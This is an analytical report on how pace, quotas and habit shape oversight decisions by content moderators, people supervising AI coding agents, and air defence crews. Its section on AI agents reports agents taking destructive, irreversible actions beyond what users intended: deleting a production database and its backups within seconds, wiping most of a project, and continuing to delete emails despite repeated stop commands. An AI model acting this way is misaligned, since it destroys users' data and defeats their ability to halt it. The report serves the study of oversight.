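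Other workplaces allow much more time. Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day* reports that former moderators, some of whom have sued YouTube, claim the company expected them to review 100 to 300 items a day with an error rate of 2% to 5%. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 employees of a chat platform they call FanBase, where experienced moderators handled 500 reports a week. The table converts these workloads into time per item, assuming an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week.

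| Moderators | Reported workload | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|
| India, Chatterjee and colleagues | 1,500 items a shift | 19 seconds |
| YouTube, former moderators' claims | 100 to 300 items a day | 1.6 to 4.8 minutes |
| FanBase, Roberts and colleagues | 500 reports a week | 4.8 minutes |

FanBase's moderators routinely asked each other for second opinions and needed a colleague's agreement before deleting a very large chat room. The team once discussed a case of election misinformation for an hour or two. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of pace either, because FanBase employed its moderators directly, let them help write the rules and supported them better than most companies do. A report there could also concern an entire chat room, which takes longer to judge than a single post.

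### How a quota changes which harm gets through

The earlier formula for the acceptance threshold assumed that a correct decision costs nothing. For a moderator with a quota, every action costs time, even when it is right. If taking action costs t, it is worthwhile only when

p > (B + t) / (B + H)

Suppose leaving a harmful post alone causes a loss of 9 (H) and acting on a harmless one causes a loss of 1 (B), whether the right response is removal or de-ranking. A moderator with time to spare (t = 0) acts on any post more than 10% likely to be harmful. If a quota adds a loss of 0.5 for each step, the threshold rises to 20% for removal, which takes two steps, and 30% for de-ranking, which takes four. If a tighter quota triples the loss per step, the thresholds become 40% and 70%.

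In this example, impersonations now stay up unless the moderator is at least 70% sure, because the menu has two extra steps. The moderator still thinks both harms are as bad as before, and the platform hasn't decided to tolerate impersonation.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar result for people who check AI-generated work. In their model, a reviewer looks closely at an item only if its apparent risk is above

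cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error).

In the example, the same number of items arrives, but more of them look risky. Careful checks then take up more of the reviewers' time, and each minute of checking delays the other items more. The reviewers therefore skip checks on items with a risk of up to 33%, rather than 11%, even though a missed error does as much harm as before.

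Bartolucci and Vivo did not test this theoretical result on reviewers. It also describes reviewers who make the best use of limited time for the organisation as a whole. A quota also limits the time a moderator can spend on each post, but a manager sets it and can demand more speed than the delays justify. Ofcom points out that moderators may never clear a backlog, since there are always more posts that a classifier considers slightly suspicious. If a quota makes moderators get through more of those posts but take less care with the worst ones, it could increase the total harm.

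### Which posts take longer

Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, measured how long people take to judge hate speech. He showed each of 1,854 American adults a policy similar to Twitter's and 15 pairs of invented posts, and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break the policy. The median time to the first click was 11.2 seconds and the mean was 15.1.

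People took about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one. In those cases, they had to consider less obvious features, such as a post's topic or who had posted it. They were fastest when one post contained a homophobic or racist term and the other was innocuous.

The harder pairs took at most 19.6 seconds on average (the mean plus 4.5 seconds), about as long as the Indian moderators were allowed in total. This doesn't show that 19 seconds is too short, because Davidson's participants were not moderators and compared two posts instead of judging one. A trained moderator might be faster, but has a longer rulebook to apply and still has to carry out the decision.

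The quota is also an average, so moderators can spend longer on a difficult post if they save time on others. If one item in ten takes a minute, the other nine must take less than 15 seconds each. Moderators who fall behind can catch up most easily by hurrying or skipping the difficult items, and Chatterjee and colleagues saw them do this.

Less shocking items can be harder to judge. A FanBase moderator said that gore took about two seconds to recognise, whereas reports of extremism took much more work. TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to platforms, found in its own study that moderators worried about having to rush less severe content, which needs more interpretation, and that this pace could lower their accuracy. Some preferred graphic content because it was easier to judge. A flat quota is therefore likely to do the most damage to decisions about milder, more ambiguous harms.

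### What successful appeals can show

No published study seems to have measured how moderators' error rates change with the time they spend on each item. The closest public data come from appeals under the Digital Services Act, the European Union law that gives users of online platforms a right to challenge moderation decisions.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a 39% reversal rate for the second half of 2025 among large platforms that disclosed outcomes. TikTok reversed 46% and YouTube 10%.

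These figures do not show that TikTok's moderators make more errors or work faster than YouTube's. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users or accounts for repeatedly making unfounded complaints, so it may receive more weak appeals. The figures also combine decisions by people and by software, and do not measure how long decisions took. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* warns that many successful appeals can mean either many mistakes or a good appeals process.

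Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with 52% of platforms' removals and 63% of their decisions to leave content up. It disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech.

These are shares of disputed decisions, and people mostly dispute decisions that look wrong. Suppose a platform leaves up 1,000 posts and ten of those decisions are wrong. If people dispute eight of the wrong decisions and five of the right ones, the appeals body will overturn 62% of the disputed decisions, even though the platform was right 99% of the time. Civil society organisations that collect examples of hate speech also submitted many of the disputes.

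Dispute outcomes can be misleading because platforms sometimes lose by default. Maynard reports that 85.5% of independent disputes across all platforms went against the platform. But Appeals Centre Europe found for the user by default in 72% of its decisions because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Platforms lost 88% of the centre's decisions overall, and 59% when those defaults are excluded.

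Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that the law requires platforms to report the wrong numbers. Platforms must count removals and appeals, but they generally don't have to report precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) or recall (the catch rate, or share of rule-breaking posts that were removed). The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes a new standard format, which makes it easier to compare the volume of decisions but not their quality.

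Platforms could measure the effect of pace by giving some moderators half the usual quota, slipping the same test posts into everyone's queue, and calculating d-prime and c for both groups. Some of the test posts would need to be harmless. Platforms would also need to assign the quotas at random, because managers may otherwise give lighter quotas to people with harder work.

### Whether pressure favours removal

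Critics fear that removal deadlines lead platforms to remove too much. Germany's former Network Enforcement Act required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal content within seven days. A platform could be fined for breaking the law's rules on handling complaints, but the law set no matching penalty for removing legal content. In the notation used here, this asymmetry raises H relative to B and lowers the acceptance threshold.

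However, a legal deadline doesn't necessarily shorten the time for each decision. Twenty-four hours is 4,500 times as long as the Indian moderators had for an item. TSPA notes that posts usually spend most of the response time waiting in a queue, so a platform can meet a deadline by hiring more people or reordering the queue. It can also demand faster decisions, and in that case the deadline would affect judgment. Unlike a flat quota, the German law allowed more time for less obvious cases.

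The EU's rule for terrorist content is stricter but leaves the moderator less to decide. A platform must remove the content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. Because the authority has already judged the post, the order works more like a preset limit than a short decision window. The rule could still encourage platforms to remove doubtful posts before they receive an order.

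Some evidence suggests that platforms sometimes remove too much. Davy describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra actions were mistakes. Not everyone appeals, so the true error rate is unknown. New rules or software changes could also have caused the increase, with no change in how fast people worked.

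Employers can push moderators in either direction through audits. TSPA suggests that when someone faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm, it may be worth encouraging moderators to err on the side of action, even if they raise several false alarms for each miss they avoid. Moderators who follow this advice have a lower acceptance threshold because their employer chose it.

Other pressures leave harmful posts up. A post usually stays visible while it waits, and skipping it takes no time. Platforms also miss some posts before a moderator can judge them. digiQ, a Slovak organisation, took hate speech in Slovak to Appeals Centre Europe, which overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the cases it could review. Most of these posts had either escaped the automatic filters or received no assessment from the platform. They are evidence of poor coverage, not of how much harm a hurried moderator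 will accept.

A faster pace leads moderators to choose whatever is quickest. That can be deleting a highlighted word or ignoring an item that needs four steps, so the effect of pace on moderation doesn't always run in the same direction.

### Desensitisation

Moderators might also let more through because repeated exposure has made harmful material seem less serious. This desensitisation would be a real change in risk tolerance, with a lower H.

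Moderators see enough distressing material that it could plausibly make them more lenient. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 19 American moderators reported spending an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and 17 of them handled material showing physical or sexual abuse of children. But these figures don't show whether the moderators judged the images more leniently afterwards.

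Desensitisation is a poor explanation for the Indian moderators' shortcuts. It should develop over months of exposure and mainly affect reactions to shocking material, but the audio moderator skipped items marked for de-ranking, such as impersonations, and explained that de-ranking took time. Moderators who had stopped caring about harm would also have little reason to remove posts that only needed de-ranking.

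Emotional numbing could also affect discrimination, the ability to tell violations from acceptable content. The FanBase moderator recognised gore by an immediate physical reaction, and someone who had lost that reaction might take longer to identify gore or miss it when hurried. An experiment with *HateBuffer* (2025), a tool that makes hate speech less offensive to read, is consistent with this. People took longer to review the softened posts and were no less tired, perhaps because the milder wording made violations harder to spot.

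Boredom is another possible explanation. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) compares moderation to assembly line work, with short, repetitive tasks that are often monotonous. A bored moderator may stop reading carefully without becoming more tolerant of what a post contains.

A quota makes these explanations hard to separate from haste, because it sets both how long moderators spend on each item and how many items they see. Comparing new and experienced moderators on the same quota would help, although the people who stay in the job may differ from those who leave.

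Exposure could even make moderators stricter. Spence and colleagues explain that people who regularly see traumatic material can develop secondary traumatic stress, whose symptoms include hypervigilance, or constant alertness to threats. A hypervigilant moderator might see danger in harmless posts and remove more of them. Spence and colleagues also say that large studies of the psychological effects of moderation are lacking, so it isn't clear which reaction is more common.

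## Usage records and interviews on how people supervise AI agents

Unlike content moderators, whose managers set their pace, people who use AI agents mostly choose how closely to supervise them. The companies that make the agents keep records of those choices. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they rarely show whether an approved action was harmful.

### From approving to watching

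Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

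These figures could mean that people tolerate more risk as they get used to the agent. Anthropic prefers another explanation, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. That would be a move from approval mode to veto mode.

The shift to auto-approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if users interrupt far more often when they aren't approving each step. Suppose both kinds of session have the same number of turns, and each kind has a fixed interruption rate. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as the share of auto-approved sessions rises from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the rest. Anthropic could check this, but it reports the two trends separately. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need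 more human input. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default, some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before they reach 750 sessions.

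People seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer them, not to prevent harm. The most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. While 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, only 34% said they did because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands are presumably rarer than misunderstandings, so the lower figure doesn't show that developers ignore them.

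Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. This is some evidence against the idea that people replace approval with something equally protective. But Wu and colleagues did not test whether developers who watch the agent closely are more likely to approve actions without close review.

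Much supervision happens after the agent has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had chosen to log them publicly. The developers interrupted only 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. These developers also set limits beforehand and planned the work with the agent, but they settled for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a shortcut that would miss the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

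Many people seem to change how they supervise agents. None of these studies measured how much the new method catches, so it is unclear whether people also accept more harm.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving prompts reflexively.

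Even a careful reviewer approves nearly all requests when nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful. A reviewer who catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones will approve about 97% of all requests. Another who rejects 3% of requests at random will have about the same approval rate but catch, on average, only 3% of the harmful ones.

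Automated reviewers don't get bored, yet they also let most actions through. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer in Cursor, a rival coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and many routine commands never reach it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. A human rejection rate of 3% is therefore unremarkable. The rate matters less than whether people reject the right actions, and Anthropic's controlled test suggests that they often don't, since testers caught about one dangerous command in seven.

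The rise from 93% to 97% means the rejection rate more than halved in five months. Users may have become more tolerant, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. The slower pace might partly explain this, since an agent presents plans much less often than it asks to run commands. But plans are also easier to understand than shell commands, and users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they think it is dangerous. The gap between 39% and 3% can't show which of these differences matters most.

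Approval rates also leave out actions that never produce a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

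These rules are preset limits, and broad ones can allow far more than the user needs. Someone who allows all Python commands to run a test has also allowed the agent to delete files with Python next month. The rules should also lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts, because people tend to write rules for requests they always approve. This makes the 97% figure more surprising than it would be if every action needed approval, though it still doesn't prove carelessness.

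### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

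These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the system flags each kind, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose the system flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm then occurs in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 10,000, which makes auto mode slightly worse. If the system flags manual sessions more often, manual approval compares even worse with auto mode than it does in the published figures.

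Users also choose which mode to work in. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so people who follow this advice will use manual approval where serious harm is most likely. But auto mode lets agents work for longer, which creates more opportunities for harm in each session.

A "manually approved" session may also contain commands that nobody reviewed, because the user's standing rules allowed them. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage could come from checking commands that manual users had exempted. The comparison shows that manual approval does not prevent all serious harm, but it is weak evidence about how much safer the classifier is. It also does not measure tempo.

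### Deadlines, habit, trust and convenience

Usage records rarely show why people stop checking. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Two interviewees said deadlines made them check less. One said that with three hours to deliver some work, they would read none of the code and ship it once it had passed a test. The other said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

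In both cases, the pressure came from a delivery date, not from the agent's speed. Delay does more harm when a deadline is close, which could by itself explain the looser approval. The first practitioner had also switched from reading the code to testing it.

Another interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The interviewee felt that constant clicking defeats the purpose of a faster tool, but did not say that ten seconds is too short to judge a request. This is better evidence that a fast tempo makes checking inconvenient than that it worsens judgment.

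Habit and trust can reduce scrutiny at any pace. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents to the permissions questions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. About a third paid less attention once the agent had proved reliable. That trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

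In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning. The question combined lack of time, fatigue and too much information in a single answer, so the results can't separate time pressure from the other two causes. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may not notice how little they read.

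Many practitioners said they are more cautious when the stakes are higher, as they should be under the threshold formula. About three-quarters checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where mistakes do less damage.

Wu and colleagues' results fit that picture less well. In their survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. For six of the seven types, developers who worked on safety-critical systems were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to do so (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't).

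The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more loosely. Ignorance of the risks is therefore unlikely to explain most of the loose approval. Personal habit may matter more. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, accounted for only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained.

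Half of the developers sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who did this more often tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others and to find approval requests more demanding, but both correlations were weak (about 0.2). Anthropic found that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks sent through its API, which other companies use to build on its models, and in 67% of actions on complex ones. The company suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

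Anthropic may be able to isolate the effect of tempo because it offers a fast mode in which the same model generates output 2.5 times as quickly. Comparing the same user's decisions at both speeds would keep habit and trust roughly constant. But people might choose fast mode when they are already in a hurry, so Anthropic would need to assign the speed at random. It would also need to plant test requests with known answers.

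### Reports of damaged files

Public reports of harm cover some mistakes that approval rates leave out. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, most of them from the software site GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do; a few reports involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but can authorise any code the script contains. Approving such a request is a failure of discrimination, and a slower pace would help only if the reviewer used the time to open the script.

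Automatic approval is harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session, but that burden could come from the number of prompts, how fast they arrive, or both. Users may also have accepted a risk in one situation and later faced it in another. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

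The reports also show a limit to watching the agent instead of approving its actions. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that indicated when they noticed it, yet some or all of the damage was permanent in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. Both figures may be too high for agent mistakes in general, because people are less likely to report damage they never notice or can easily undo.

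Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. The agents in Baumann and colleagues' data took about nine actions per user prompt, so at that rate one would take an irreversible action about every 14 prompts. Most would be harmless, such as sending an email the user wanted to send. But to prevent a harmful one, the user has to interrupt the agent before the action finishes.

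### Harm that finishes before anyone can react

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* covers 695 incidents from two public databases, involving many kinds of AI agent, including chatbots. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop it. The agent was working with high autonomy in 54 of those.

That proportion doesn't measure how much autonomy increases the risk, because the databases contain only reported incidents and the study defines high autonomy partly by how little the user is involved while the agent works. The cases are more useful for showing how users lose the chance to intervene.

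In one case, a Cursor agent was doing routine work in a test environment for a company called PocketOS. It used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains, but that could also be used to delete production data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and all of its volume-level backups. The fastest group in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took 16 seconds to judge an action, so someone working at that speed would not have reached a decision before the deletion finished.

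Other agents never paused for approval. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left. A more cautious overseer would have made no difference, because the firm didn't require anyone to approve the export.

Even an overseer who notices the harm in time may not have a working way to stop it. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting emails from her inbox and used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

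## Investigations of air defence shootdowns

Air defence crews have overseen fast, lethal machines for decades. When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators can examine recorded data and question the people involved, which lets them reconstruct a single decision far better than they could from usage records. But these investigations follow mistakes, so they rarely cover crews that correctly held fire.

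In air defence, an operator who misses an error by the automated system can let it destroy a friendly aircraft, and one who raises a false alarm about the system can let a real threat reach the crew.

### How Patriot fires

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, its computer classifies it, and the crew add what they know from other sources. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an approval mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, a veto mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

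John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He considers its automatic mode nearly all or nothing, because operators can influence an engagement at only a few points. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. Hawley had found in early studies that the computer's rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

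That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. These left too little time for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it then reduced crews' training and experience. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that crews again used a fully automatic mode against ballistic missiles in the 2003 war, while operators monitored it.

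### The RAF Tornado, March 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but got no reply. The object now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

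Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power loss that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF. Its computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on many such missiles worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

The crew also had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado was one of a pair, and the other aircraft's IFF was working, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional development. With a fuller picture, the crew might have seen two friendly aircraft returning.

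The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false warnings. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, close to the ten-second veto that Cummings describes. The Cove gives three minutes from the first classification to the Tornado's destruction. These figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The board's estimate of one minute seems the most reliable for the decision window, since the board had the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The difference matters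 because a crew might manage to query a neighbouring unit in a minute but probably not in ten seconds.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a real missile. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". In the threshold formula, the harm from holding fire (B) is very high for a crew that believes its own lives are at stake. Such a crew could reasonably fire despite some doubt, even if it cared a great deal about not hitting a friendly aircraft.

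### The Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado loss, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, the Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile, which has its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

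The standby order had turned a veto mode into a kind of approval mode, in which making a launcher ready counted as approval. Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. On his account, the director had not yet decided to accept the risk of a shot. A slower pace might have helped the director remember what the order would do, but so might a clearer label on the control.

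US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), personnel at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, so in this version people did decide to fire. Their confidence would have been reasonable if the batteries' errors were independent, but matching reports are much weaker evidence if the same interference misled both batteries.

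The investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. This finding is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's friendly fire incidents and warned that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

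### How rules changed the accepted risk

Much of the risk that Patriot crews took in 2003 came from decisions others had made earlier. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles. Hawley notes that risk tolerance is very high in a nuclear war.

Under the threshold formula, if letting a nuclear warhead through is 999 times as bad as destroying something friendly, the system should fire unless the object is more than 99.9% likely to be friendly. If the two errors are equally bad, it should hold fire once that chance passes 50%. Patriot's designers may not have copied an explicit threshold, but they took a system meant for the edge of space and used it in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely.

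The rules of engagement also allowed a battery to fire in self-defence at an object that met preset criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so once the computer had classified an object as one, much of the decision to fire was already made. The British board concluded that the rules weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. It also thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given what was known about Iraq's weapons.

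The standby order was meant to reduce the risk to friendly aircraft by adding a human decision. After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, and Hawley says the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Patriot units did not fire again in that war, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

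The new rule almost eliminated the chance that Patriot would hit another friendly aircraft, but it made a false alarm very likely if another missile came. The machines were as fast as before, and nobody had to change the crews' attitude to risk. Anyone who looked only at how often the crews fired would have seen a sudden fall and might have mistaken it for new caution.

The Army later found a less drastic solution. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes Weapon Safe, a feature that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Like standby, it prevents automatic shots, but without standby's drawbacks.

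### Two engagements in eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. With one fewer mistaken engagement the rate would have been 10%, and with one more, 25%. If every engagement carried the same independent risk, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. One aircraft was shot down before the standby order and one after it, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the order made Patriot safer.

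The rate also depends on what one counts. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units had millions of possible chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million chances and one in a million led to a mistaken shot, two aircraft would be lost. Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so those two mistakes would make up 18% of its 11 engagements even though such errors were rare.

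The share of missile warnings that are false is more useful to a crew than the system's overall accuracy. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did in Iraq, a large share of warnings can be false even if the system is accurate overall. Operators who are correctly told that the system almost never misidentifies an aircraft could therefore still trust its warnings too much.

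None of these rates measures the crews' risk tolerance. That would require knowing how often they saw a false warning and held fire.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter.

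The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The investigators suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

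A later explanation relies less on stress. The ship's combat system had given the airliner a new track number, and its old number then passed to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read accurate data about the wrong aircraft. More time might have let someone notice the mix-up, but a calm crew could have made the same mistake.

The captain also had reason to fear holding fire. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back. An officer who remembered this might need less evidence of an attack before firing, because it made the harm from holding fire during a real attack easy to imagine. That would change the acceptance threshold, but because of an earlier disaster and not the pace of events.

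Hawley lists the Vincennes among several accidents that human factors specialists had discussed widely, but he found no mention of these accidents in the documents from the Army's programme for fitting Patriot to its operators. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, compare the Vincennes and Patriot cases with two other air defence failures that destroyed airliners. They argue that operators can't exercise deliberate control because the systems are too fast, the tasks are too complex and the demands on people are too great. They treat speed as one of several causes and don't show how much safer the job would be if only the speed changed.

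### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed just behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group that had attacked the Navy repeatedly over the previous year.

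The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports. They also found that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns or relied too heavily on the ship's technology.

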